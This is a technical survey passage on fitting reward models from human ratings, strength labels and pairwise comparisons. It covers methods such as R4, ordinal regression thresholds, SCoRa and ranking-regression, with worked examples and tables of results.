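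*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) builds on this method by fitting the same ratings both as categories and as continuous values. Fitting them as continuous values reintroduces the assumption that differences between class numbers are meaningful.

### Using only the order of the classes

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that the class formula favours similar rewards for clips with the same rating. They describe it as pulling every clip towards the middle of its class. In the top and bottom classes it instead pushes clips towards the ends of the scale, but this also favours similar rewards for clips that may differ in quality.

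Their method, R4, drops the boundaries. At each step it draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and compares the ranks with the classes. Suppose the true classes are 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks the same clips 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 ≈ 0.67

An ordinary rank jumps when two clips change places, which gives training no gradient to follow. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the predictions.

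Kharyal and colleagues prove that the solutions are "minimal and complete", meaning that a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it gives every clip in a higher class more reward than every clip in a lower class. The proof assumes that the rater never puts a clip in the wrong class, that the reward model can represent the rater's true reward, and that the soft ranks are exact (a second theorem allows small errors in them).

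The result guarantees that R4 adds no assumption about spacing, but it doesn't guarantee that R4 finds the right reward. For one bad, one neutral and one good clip, total rewards of 0, 1 and 100 fit the classes perfectly, and so do 0, 99 and 100, although the two sets can make different policies optimal. The reward R4 learns depends on the other clips and on how the neural network generalises.

R4 nevertheless worked well on simulated robots. It did better than White and colleagues' method on three tasks with fixed datasets. With feedback collected during training, it reached a higher final reward on four of six tasks than four competing methods, three of which learned from comparisons. The tests counted one rating and one comparison as equal amounts of feedback, although a comparison requires a person to watch two clips.

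In a user study, eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks. They chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class, and people often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same simulator reward. R4 still learned faster and reached higher rewards than the earlier rating method on both tasks (p < 0.006). Participants reported a workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but none of them gave comparisons, so the study does not show that rating is easier than comparing. The results suggest that the order of the ratings can be enough to learn from on tasks where many ranked clips constrain the same reward function.

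### Turning strength labels into numbers

Strength labels such as "much better" raise the opposite problem, because they are already comparisons and it is unclear how to use the strength without inventing a meaning for it. Some teams avoid this problem. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of strength, merged the top two, and discarded the pairs with weaker labels.

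Others assign a number to each label by hand. If Δ is the reward gap in favour of the preferred response, there are three common losses:

- **Margin:** −log σ(Δ − m)
- **Weight:** −w · log σ(Δ)
- **Soft label:** −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* lists typical values for each. The last column follows from the soft-label loss, which is smallest when Δ = log(p / (1 − p)).

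| Label | Margin m | Weight w | Soft label p | Gap implied by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.6 |

These margins treat the labels as evenly spaced. A "significantly better" pair with a gap of 3 gets the same push from training as a "negligibly better" pair with a gap of 0. The weights make one strong label count as much as three weak ones, which affects which errors training corrects first, but they do not set a gap. Soft labels make the strongest assumption, since they fix a target for every gap. With the values in the table, "significantly better" means nearly five times as large an improvement as "negligibly better", a ratio that no labeller confirmed.

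### When a label stands for a share of the population

Liu and colleagues give a condition under which soft labels are correct. Let Z be the number attached to a label, from 0 for "B is better" to 1 for "A is better". The condition, which they call marginal unbiasedness, is

average of Z = share of the population that prefers A to B

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With only two labels, annotators should answer 1 in 80% of cases. If a tie counts as 0.5, they could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%, which also averages 0.8. The soft-label loss is linear in the label Z, so both sets of labels lead to the same reward model with unlimited data.

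Finer labels help when data are limited because they vary less around the average. In this example the variance is 0.16 with two labels and 0.06 with three, and it would be zero if every annotator could report 0.8 exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that moving from two labels to more never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on overfitting, though the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

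To meet the condition, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This makes the label cardinal by definition, and under the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. It also makes the annotators' job harder, because they must now predict other people's choices. If they say "slightly better" when only 60% would agree, the label implies a gap of 1.1 when it should be 0.4. Liu and colleagues appeal to the wisdom of crowds, citing a contest in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged within a pound of the truth. But those guessers shared a familiar unit, and annotators may not have a similarly shared sense of what 75% agreement looks like.

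In their experiments, a large reward model generated labels that met the condition by construction. Small reward models trained on these labels had the following accuracy on a separate benchmark:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

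Most of the gain came from adding a tie option, and all the label types did about equally well on data similar to the training set. The results show how much finer labels help when annotators are unbiased, but real annotators may not be.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Ties greatly improved the predicted probabilities, probably because they stop the model from widening the gap between scores in every pair, but accuracy on the separate benchmark rose in some cases and fell in others. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model that gives everything the same score fits them perfectly.

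### Learning the boundaries between labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* estimates the spacing from the data instead. It uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward gap s between A and B, plus logistic noise, falls somewhere on a line, and thresholds ζ divide the line into labels. With four thresholds there are five labels, and the probability of a label is

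P(label) = σ(ζ_upper − s) − σ(ζ_lower − s)

where ζ_lower and ζ_upper are the thresholds on either side of it. The lowest label has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If the gap is 1, the probability of "A slightly better" is σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.7311 − 0.3775, or about 35%. The full set of probabilities is:

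| Label | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| B slightly better | 25.8% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| About equal | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| A slightly better | 25.8% | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| A much better | 11.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Training fits the reward model and the thresholds together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. Unlike in plain Bradley–Terry training, a weak preference is evidence against a large reward gap. The label "A slightly better" is most probable at a gap of 1.25 and less probable at a gap of 3.

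The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how far apart the labels are, but it assumes that the noise is logistic and equally large on every pair, and that all annotators use the same thresholds on every prompt. If one annotator marks a response "much better" for avoiding a small factual slip and another does so only for avoiding a dangerous error, a single set of thresholds can't represent both. The labels are only ordinal, so the reward gets its cardinal meaning from the noise model.

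The training data can also fail to determine the scale of the rewards. If the model sorts every training pair into the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. The researchers prevent this by adding a penalty on large thresholds, but the size of the rewards then depends on the penalty rather than on people's judgements.

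The researchers tested the method with three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, 12 settings in all. The version with thresholds mirrored around zero had the best average score in seven of them, and one of the hand-set losses was best in four. This advantage was modest, but the gain in predicting strength was clearer. On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the label to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the models that were trained with hand-set numbers and had thresholds fitted afterwards.

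The paper also reports that the average margin on wrongly ordered pairs was 87% smaller than with plain Bradley–Terry training. Much of this drop may be a change of scale, since the threshold penalty keeps all rewards small. The number of errors, a fairer measure, fell by 35%. In another test, moving labels by one level hardly affected benchmark scores, even when the researchers moved every label. Learned thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift, whereas fixed margins would give the shifted labels the wrong gaps.

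### From comparisons back to grades

Comparisons can also be converted into grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model on plain comparisons to give each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. For each pair, training raises the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, this method did 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points better than the Bradley–Terry loss.

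Training uses only the order of the grades, but the final reward is their probability-weighted average, which assumes the grades are evenly spaced. Suppose response A always gets a 6, and response B gets a 4 or a 9 with equal probability. Each beats the other half the time, so the loss treats them as equal, but B has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. The researchers tried using the most probable grade instead of the average, but this produced so many ties that accuracy fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points.

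One method adds absolute judgements to comparisons by using labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to steer a response's grades towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. It still uses pairs without these labels as ordinary comparisons. On role-playing conversations with detailed human labels, the overall score rose from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when the training set also included general comparisons without quality labels. On general data, where an AI system assigned the labels and people made only simple corrections, accuracy rose on two benchmarks and fell on another at every model size.

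Quality labels give the grades the same meaning across prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do. But the developers chose to give each quality level three grades of equal width, and the labels don't show that going from bad to normal is worth as much as going from normal to good.

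## How can ratings and comparisons be fitted in one statistical model?

A joint statistical model treats ratings and comparisons as arising from the same latent utility, so neither has to be converted into the other. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make all the judgements together most probable.

### The joint likelihood

In one joint model, each answer i has an unknown utility uᵢ. A rating of the answer equals a · uᵢ + b plus Gaussian noise with variance v, where a is the number of rating points per unit of utility and b is the expected rating at zero utility. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same utilities. In this model, judgements are independent once the utilities are fixed, so a rating that is high by chance doesn't make the answer more likely to win a comparison.

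The probabilities of independent judgements multiply, so their logarithms add. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the utilities,

log-likelihood = −Σ (sᵢ − a·uᵢ − b)² / (2v) + Σ log σ(u_w − u_l)

The first sum runs over the ratings sᵢ, and the second over the comparisons, each with a winner w and a loser l. Apart from the sign, the sums are the squared-error loss for ratings and the usual loss for comparisons. The noise variance v sets their relative weight.

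That gives a meaning to the weight λ that engineers pick by hand when they add the two losses. With N ratings, M comparisons, a = 1 and b = 0, maximising the joint likelihood is the same as minimising

rating loss + (2vM/N) · comparison loss

Choosing λ therefore means assuming that the variance of the rating noise is λN/(2M). The dataset of Chinese paintings has 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons, so even setting λ = 1 implies a noise variance of about 0.04, with ratings typically off by only a fifth of a point. If they are typically off by a full point, λ should be about 24. An engineer can still choose λ by testing several values on held-out data, which indirectly estimates the noise.

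The easiest assumption to violate is that errors in ratings and comparisons are independent. If one person misreads an answer, then rates it and compares it with another, both judgements contain the same mistake. The model treats them as two independent pieces of evidence, so its uncertainty estimates are too small.

### An example with two answers

Suppose four people rate each of two answers, A and B, and the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 1. A's average rating is 1.0 point higher than B's. Each average has variance 0.25, so the difference between them has variance 0.5. A also wins 30 of 40 separate comparisons. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap is log(30/10), or about 1.10, with a variance of approximately 1/(40 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 0.133.

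The joint estimate weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The ratings have a precision of 2 and the comparisons 7.5, so the combined gap is

(2 × 1.0 + 7.5 × 1.10) / 9.5 ≈ 1.08

This calculation assumes that one rating point equals one unit of utility on the comparison scale. If a point equals two units instead, the gap estimated from the ratings is 2.0 and its standard deviation also doubles, so its variance quadruples.

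| | One point is worth one unit | One point is worth two units |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the ratings (variance) | 1.0 (0.5) | 2.0 (2.0) |
| Gap from the comparisons (variance) | 1.10 (0.133) | 1.10 (0.133) |
| Ratings' share of the weight | 21% | 6% |
| Combined gap (variance) | 1.08 (0.105) | 1.16 (0.125) |

The ratings now imply a much larger gap, but they lose most of their weight, so the estimate changes only a little. A wrong unit has little effect here because the comparisons are much more precise than the ratings. It would have a far larger effect with 400 ratings and the same 40 comparisons.

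Tuning λ can't correct a wrong unit. If an engineer wrongly assumes that a point is worth one unit, every choice of λ gives an estimate between 1.0 and 1.10, but the right answer is 1.16.

One remedy is to fit the unit, a, along with the utilities, but this makes the ratings nearly useless when there are only two answers. Some value of a will make the ratings match whatever gap the comparisons imply, so the ratings add no information about the gap's size. With three or more answers they do add some, because a single value of a has to fit all the gaps.

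### Fitting the unit on real data

In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) fitted one model to people's ratings and comparisons of distorted images, so that they could merge datasets of the two kinds. Their model uses Thurstone's Gaussian noise for the comparisons and assumes that ratings convert linearly to the comparison scale. It estimates the quality of each image, the slope and offset of the conversion, and the ratio c of rating noise to comparison noise. One unit on the final scale is the gap in quality at which 75% of people choose the better image, so 30 wins out of 40 suggest a gap of one unit.

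The key assumption, that a straight line relates ratings to the scale derived from comparisons, held up fairly well. The absolute correlation between average ratings and that scale was 0.98 on 60 compressed videos and 0.90 on images from TID2013, a collection of more than 3,000 distorted images. For a few of the worst images, the comparisons indicated a greater loss of quality than the ratings did, as one would expect if raters had reached the bottom of the rating scale. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues judged this too little evidence to justify using a curve instead.

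The line may also differ from one subject to another. The experiment that produced the video data, reported in *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* (Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, 2018), showed a strong linear relationship between the two kinds of judgement, but it varied with the content of the video. Adding comparisons between different videos improved the relationship. Comparisons of AI answers are almost always between answers to the same prompt, so a developer who fits one conversion factor for all prompts usually lacks the equivalent comparisons across prompts.

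The noise ratio also varied. Ratings were noisier than comparisons for the videos (c = 1.5) and for TID2013 (c = 1.24), but less noisy for LIVE, another image collection (c = 0.8). Like Shah and colleagues, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot study, in their case to estimate c. A weight λ reused from another dataset could easily favour the wrong source.

They also refitted four of Shah and colleagues' crowd-work tasks that have true answers. The table gives the root-mean-square error for each kind of data.

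| Task | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both | Noise ratio c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.91 |
| Ages from photographs | 0.442 | no estimate | 0.388 | 0.76 |
| Pitch of sounds | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 1.74 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.81 |

Combining ratings and comparisons gave the lowest error on the distance and age datasets. On the sound and spelling datasets, it did worse than the better source alone, even though it used all of that source's data plus the other's. If the model is right, extra data should reduce the error on average, so the worse results come from either chance or a false assumption in the model. Four small datasets are not enough to tell which.

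A joint model can also help when the comparisons don't connect all the items. In the age-guessing task, the photographs fell into separate groups with no comparisons between them, so comparisons alone couldn't place all the photographs on one scale. Adding the ratings made this possible by linking the groups.

### SCoRa: a rating as a comparison with a threshold

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a more general model, SCoRa ("Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings"). SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison between the rated item and an imaginary item, the threshold, whose position the model learns. Items well above the threshold tend to get good ratings, and items well below it bad ones.

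SCoRa builds on a family of models that Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, defined so that comparisons could have graded answers. To get a model from this family, a developer specifies only how people would answer if the two items were equally good. This distribution is the root law, f. If item A leads item B by a gap z, the probability of an answer r is then proportional to

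f(r) · exp(r · z)

Suppose people can answer −1 (B is better), 0 (a tie) or 1 (A is better), and give each answer a third of the time when the items are equally good. At a gap of 1 in A's favor, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. If the only possible answers are −1 and 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

SCoRa uses one root law, f, for comparisons and another, g, for ratings. Write θₐ for the score of item a and θ₀ for the threshold. In the simplest version, where each item has its own score, the loss is

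Σ θₐ²/(2σ²) + θ₀²/(2σ₀²)
+ Σ over comparisons [Φ_f(θ_b − θ_c) − r · (θ_b − θ_c)]
+ Σ over ratings [Φ_g(θₐ − θ₀) − t · (θₐ − θ₀)]

In this loss, r is the answer to a comparison of items b and c, and t is a rating of item a. The function Φ_f(z) is the logarithm of the average of exp(r · z) under the root law f, and Φ_g is the same for g. The first line penalises extreme values and comes from Gaussian priors on the scores and threshold, with variances σ² and σ₀². The other lines are the negative log-likelihoods of the comparisons and ratings. The loss has no λ because the root laws already determine how much each judgement counts.

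In a fuller version, the score is a weighted sum of an item's known features, so the model can score items that nobody has judged. Without features, an item that never appears in the data gets a score of zero, as *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) points out for the comparison-only case.

### What SCoRa guarantees

The loss has exactly one minimum, so the result doesn't depend on where the computation starts. Φ_f and Φ_g are always convex, meaning that they curve upwards, and the terms with r and t are linear, so they don't affect the curvature. The penalties on the first line add a fixed amount of upward curvature in every direction, which rules out a second minimum.

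The fitted scores also move in the same direction as the data. The slope of Φ_f at a gap z is the average answer the model predicts at that gap. A new comparison equal to this average leaves the gap between the two items unchanged, a stronger one widens it and a weaker one narrows it. Fageot and colleagues call a related property monotonicity: raising a rating can't shrink the item's lead over the threshold, and changing a comparison in favour of one item can't shrink its lead over the other.

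Their final guarantee bounds how far the scores can move when one judgement is added, removed or changed, which limits the harm from a few misclicks or attempts to manipulate the result. The bound requires a limit on the answers people can give, so it fails for a Gaussian root law, which allows answers of any size. It is also loose. With prior variances of 1, answers between −1 and 1, and no shared features, it allows one such change to move the list of scores by a total distance of 4, which is more than the typical distance of a score from zero.

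These guarantees about how the fitted scores behave hold for any data. A model with the wrong unit also satisfies all of them, so they don't show that the scores are right.

### Where SCoRa assumes a common unit

SCoRa has no conversion factor like the *a* in the joint likelihood. The gap between two items enters the comparison formula in the same way that the gap between an item and the threshold enters the rating formula, so the root laws have to make the units match.

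For example, suppose people rate items on five levels, which a developer codes as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with a root law that makes all five equally likely. An item with an average rating of 0.45 then lies about one unit above the threshold. If the developer instead codes the levels as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average doubles to 0.9, but the estimated distance falls to half a unit. Every gap implied by the ratings is halved, even though the raters' judgments and the evidence from comparisons are unchanged.

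How comparisons are coded matters in the same way. If the answers are coded as −1 and 1, a gap of z corresponds to odds of e^(2z) to 1, so 30 wins out of 40 imply a gap of 0.55 instead of the usual 1.10.

A Gaussian root law makes the assumption especially clear. If its variance is s², the ratings have variance s² and an average of s² times the item's lead over the threshold, so s² sets both the noise in the ratings and how much they rise with utility. If ratings of an item at the threshold have a standard deviation of 2 points, the model also assumes that one unit of utility raises the average rating by 4 points. The model of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fits these two quantities separately. A SCoRa user has to get the same effect by choosing the root law and the coding well.

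### SCoRa in simulation

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa only on simulated judgements. In the first test, 100 items had normally distributed scores, ratings and comparisons counted equally toward the budget, and the program chose at random which items to rate or compare. The researchers used the budget for ratings alone, comparisons alone, or half for each. Mixing gave no gain, as the three options performed nearly the same at every budget, with comparisons alone slightly ahead. In each case, the estimated scores approached a perfect correlation with the true scores as the budget grew.

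Accuracy hardly fell when this test was repeated with root laws that didn't match the data. But both root laws were wrong in the same way (Gaussian when the true ones were uniform), so the test didn't create a mismatch between the two units. The result is therefore not evidence that SCoRa still works when the common-scale assumption fails.

Mixing ratings and comparisons did help after the researchers changed several conditions. They drew the scores from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few items are far better than the rest. They measured accuracy by a weighted correlation in which an item's weight grows exponentially with its true score, so an item 5 units better than another counts about 150 times as much. They collected the ratings first and used them to choose comparisons, favouring pairs of items that seemed good. They also made comparisons cost more than ratings.

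The largest gain came in a version where items belonged to five known clusters, all answers were binary, and a comparison took as much effort as eight ratings. With total effort equal to 100,000 ratings, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for either format alone and above 0.9 for a mixture. The correlation stayed near 0.9 as long as each format got at least a tenth of the effort.

Binary ratings take little effort to collect and quickly separate good items from bad ones, but they can't separate the best items from each other. In this model, an item 5 units above the threshold gets a positive rating 99.995% of the time, and an item 10 units above gets one even more reliably. Direct comparisons can order such items, but they take more effort, and random comparisons mostly involve items that don't matter to the measure. Ratings help identify which items to compare.

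The comparison-only condition had no earlier data to guide its choice of pairs, so part of the gain might come from better-chosen pairs rather than from mixing formats. A further simulation tested this by using comparisons in the first stage too. Starting with ratings and splitting the budget about evenly between the two formats still gave the best result, but the advantage over a single format was smaller than in the clustered version.

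The amount of data is also unusually large. A budget of 100,000 allows 1,000 ratings for each of the 100 items, while an AI system's answer often gets only one judgement or a handful. Gains also appeared at smaller budgets, from 500 upwards in a version with finer-grained answers, but they were largest at high budgets. Fageot and colleagues consider the setting realistic for recommender systems, where the order of the best items matters most. For language models, it suits picking the best of many good answers better than avoiding rare terrible ones.

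### Sharing only the order

Statisticians have also built joint models that don't need a common unit. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, designed one for panels that award research grants, where judges score each proposal and then rank their favourites. They call it the Mallows–Binomial model after its two parts.

Each proposal j has a quality pⱼ between 0 and 1, with lower values better. Its scores follow a binomial distribution with an average of M · pⱼ, where M is the worst possible score. The rankings scatter around a consensus ranking, and the probability of a ranking is proportional to

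exp(−θ · d)

where d is the number of pairs that it puts in a different order from the consensus, and θ measures how strongly the judges agree. The only link between the two parts is that the consensus ranking must be the order of the qualities pⱼ.

This is the weak form of the common-scale assumption. The probability of a ranking depends only on the order of the qualities, so qualities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 make every ranking as probable as qualities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. All information about the sizes of the differences therefore comes from the scores, which the model still treats as cardinal because it assumes evenly spaced steps. Rankings change the estimated qualities only if they contradict the order of the average scores. In that case, the model either keeps the order given by the scores or moves the estimates for the affected proposals together until they tie.

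The grant data contain such a tie. Nine judges discussed 18 proposals, scored them from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, and then privately ranked their top six. Proposal 9 had a slightly better average score than proposal 5, but the judges tended to rank proposal 5 higher. The model gave both the same quality, 0.563, and placed proposal 5 first in the consensus.

Pearce and Erosheva prove that the scores and rankings determine all the model's parameters, and that the estimates approach the true values as the number of judges grows. On the grant data, they argue that the joint model gives more sensible estimates of uncertainty than models that use only one kind of data or convert one kind into the other. Nobody knows the proposals' true quality, so the data can't show whether the joint ranking was more accurate.

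Their next model gives up the weak assumption in exchange for flexibility. The Mallows–Binomial model can't use plain pairwise comparisons, and it can't easily handle judges who see different proposals. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, therefore replaced the Mallows part with the Plackett–Luce model, under which

P(A ranked above B) = σ(θ · (p_B − p_A))

The size of the difference in quality now affects the rankings, and the fitted parameter θ converts differences on the rating scale into units of choice noise. If θ is 20 and two items differ in quality by 0.1, judges prefer the better one 88% of the time. Ratings and rankings share an interval scale, as in the model of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

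In simulations of a conference with 50 papers and 50 reviewers, this model ordered the papers more accurately than average ratings did in every setting, especially when each paper had few reviews or the rating scale was coarse. This is unsurprising, since the simulated data came from the model itself and the model used rankings as well as ratings.

The 2023 model also allows for groups of judges with different preferences, which relaxes the assumption of one latent utility per item. Fitting it to a survey of 5,000 Japanese adults about ten kinds of sushi produced eight groups, including one that preferred sea urchin and one that preferred egg. A model with a single utility for each kind of sushi would have averaged these tastes.

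### Rankings as limits on scores

Conference organisers often want to keep each reviewer's scores and only add information from the reviewer's ranking. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers gave two papers the same score in more than 30% of the pairs they reviewed, so there were many ties for rankings to break. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds ranking information to the scores without any model of noise.

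Their method assumes that a reported score is a rounded version of a finer opinion. A score of 7 may therefore stand for anything from 6.5 to 7.5. The method looks for refined scores that stay within these ranges and follow each reviewer's ranking. Among the scores that do, it chooses those that minimise

(disagreement between reviewers of the same paper) + λ · (distance from the reported scores)

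with both terms measured in squares. Suppose a reviewer gives papers A and B a 7 each but ranks A higher. If λ is very large, the refined scores are 7.025 and 6.975, which are the closest to 7 that still keep the small gap the method requires. With a smaller λ, they also move towards the other reviewers' scores.

This λ sets how far a score moves towards the consensus. It doesn't weigh ratings against rankings, since both act as strict limits. To choose λ from the data, Liu and colleagues round the reported scores more coarsely, run the method with several values of λ, and keep the value that best recovers the order of the original scores.

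On reviews from the 2017 ICLR conference, the method put about 30% fewer pairs of reviews in the wrong order than the best alternative, counting a tie as half an error. One alternative already used the rankings to break ties, so much of the gain must come from the pull towards consensus. The reviewers were anonymous, so the researchers assigned reviews to reviewers at random. The conference had not collected rankings, so they derived them from the original ten-point scores and then compressed those scores to five levels.

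Rankings made in this way can never contradict the scores, which is the method's central assumption. But in the 2022 study, all seven grant judges whose scores and rankings could be compared contradicted themselves on at least two pairs of proposals, and one did so on 22. If a reviewer scores A at 6 and B at 7 but ranks A higher, no refined scores can satisfy both limits, so the organisers must change or discard one of the judgements before they can run the method.

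## How much can a second kind of feedback save?

Comparisons can reduce the number of ratings a developer needs, and a few ratings can settle questions that rankings alone can't. Researchers have proved such gains for predicting the ratings of new items, choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and voting. Most of these proofs don't rely on the common-scale assumption and require only that both kinds of feedback put the items in the same order.

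### Ranking many items and rating a few

Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, consider a developer who has a ranking of n items but noisy ratings of only m of them. Each item has d numerical features, and the developer wants to predict the average rating of any item, including new ones. Their ranking-regression algorithm has four steps:

1. Put all n items in order.
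2. Adjust the m ratings so that they never fall as the ranking rises, changing them as little as possible in squared error.
3. Give each unrated item the adjusted rating of the nearest rated item below it in the ranking.
4. Give a new item the value of the ranked item with the most similar features.

Suppose the ranking runs from answer 1, the worst, to answer 9, the best, and answers 2, 5, 6 and 9 have ratings of 2, 5, 4 and 8. The 5 and the 4 contradict the ranking, so step 2 replaces both with their average, 4.5. Step 3 then gives answers 3 and 4 a value of 2, and answers 7 and 8 a value of 4.5. (Answer 1 has no rated answer below it, so it gets a default of 0.)

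The ranking only has to match the order of the true average ratings. The ratings supply the whole numerical scale, so the algorithm never converts between units. If the steps of the rating scale represent unequal differences in quality, the same will be true of the predictions.

For a perfect ranking and ratings that change gradually with the features, the average squared error shrinks like

m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d)

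apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With ratings alone, it shrinks like m^(−2/(2+d)). Xu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on either term of the first formula by more than logarithmic factors.

With eight features, halving the error takes 32 times as many ratings if ratings are the only feedback, but only 2.8 times as many if there is also a large enough ranking. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100,000 ratings without a ranking, or about 90 ratings with a ranking of 160,000 items. But sorting 160,000 items takes about 2.8 million comparisons, even if every comparison is correct, so adding a ranking is worthwhile only if comparisons are very easy to collect or the ranking already exists.

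### Why the ranking has to be so large

The number of ratings no longer grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of ranked items still does. This is because a new item is not in the ranking, so in step 4 the algorithm uses the value of a similar item that is. With d features, halving the distance to the nearest ranked item takes about 2^d times as many ranked items, which is about four times as many for two features and a million times as many for 20.

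Better feedback on the same items can't fix this, because the error comes from the gaps between them. The lower bound on the second term holds even if every ranked item comes with a perfect rating. A developer could avoid the problem by asking people to compare each new item with the ranked ones, but a reward model has to score new responses without those comparisons.

### When the ranking contains mistakes

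If the ranking puts a share ν of all pairs in the wrong order, the error bound for ranking-regression increases by about √ν. With 1% of pairs wrong, the increase is 0.1, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it. The true increase in error may be much smaller, since the corresponding lower bound contains only ν², which is 0.0001 in this case.

The developer can limit the damage by fitting one model with the ranking and another without it, then keeping whichever better predicts a held-out set of ratings. With this check, the penalty never exceeds the error of using ratings alone, apart from the other error terms.

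The ranking can also come from noisy comparisons. If people order every pair correctly with probability at least a fixed amount above one half, an existing sorting algorithm leaves so few mistakes that, with four or more features, the guarantee is essentially unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't meet this condition, because each of two nearly equal answers wins about half the time. But misordering such answers matters little, because swapping them hardly changes either one's value.

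This noise condition also keeps the comparisons strictly ordinal. Under restrictive models such as Bradley–Terry, comparisons alone could make ratings unnecessary, which Xu and colleagues consider unnatural.

### Linear rewards need far less data

The exponential cost disappears if an item's average rating is a weighted sum of its features. Comparisons then reveal the weights relative to each other but not their overall size, because doubling every weight leaves the order of all items unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the relative weights v from comparisons and use the ratings only to find one multiplier:

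multiplier = Σ (v·xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (v·xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the list of features of the i-th rated item, v·xᵢ is their weighted sum, and yᵢ is the rating. If two items have weighted sums of 1 and 2 and ratings of 3 and 5, the multiplier is (3 + 10) / (1 + 4) = 2.6.

If the algorithm can choose which pairs people compare, and people compare them correctly, the error shrinks like 1/m + exp(−n/d), where m is the number of ratings, d is the number of features, and n is now the number of comparisons. With ratings alone, the error shrinks like d/m, so with 50 features the comparisons reduce the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 50. The proof assumes that the features follow a well-behaved distribution, such as independent Gaussians. If people order a fraction ν of random pairs incorrectly, the error bound grows by ν².

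This saving matters more for predicting ratings than for training a policy, because the multiplier only sets the scale of the reward, and engineers can adjust for that when they tune the drift penalty. In a linear model, comparisons therefore provide almost everything needed to train a policy, as long as they cover all the relevant features.

### Tests on simulated data, photographs and rental prices

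In a simulation with eight features and 1,000 perfectly ranked items, ranking-regression with about 50 noisy ratings did nearly as well as a standard method with perfect ratings of all 1,000. The advantage disappeared when the ranking contained enough mistakes. With 100 ratings, the version of ranking-regression that averaged five similar items did no better than using ratings alone when the noise behind the ranking was about twice the noise in the ratings.

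A second simulation, of the linear method with 50 features, gave each method the same total budget. Comparisons helped only if a rating cost more than about five times as much as a comparison, or three times as much if the algorithm chose which pairs to compare.

A ranking can help even if it doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the ratings. In a test on photographs, the ratings were people's true ages, while the ranking came from strangers' guesses of how old the people looked. The ranking improved predictions of true age even when every photograph in the training set was labeled with a true age.

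Xu and colleagues also collected both kinds of judgement from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw descriptions of Airbnb listings in Seattle and either estimated the nightly price of one or said which of two cost more. The training set had 357 listings with five estimates each, and two workers compared each of 1,841 pairs. Direct comparisons disagreed with the real prices 31.3% of the time, compared with 41.3% for comparisons derived from the estimates. The two tasks took about the same time, 64 seconds for a comparison and 63 for an estimate.

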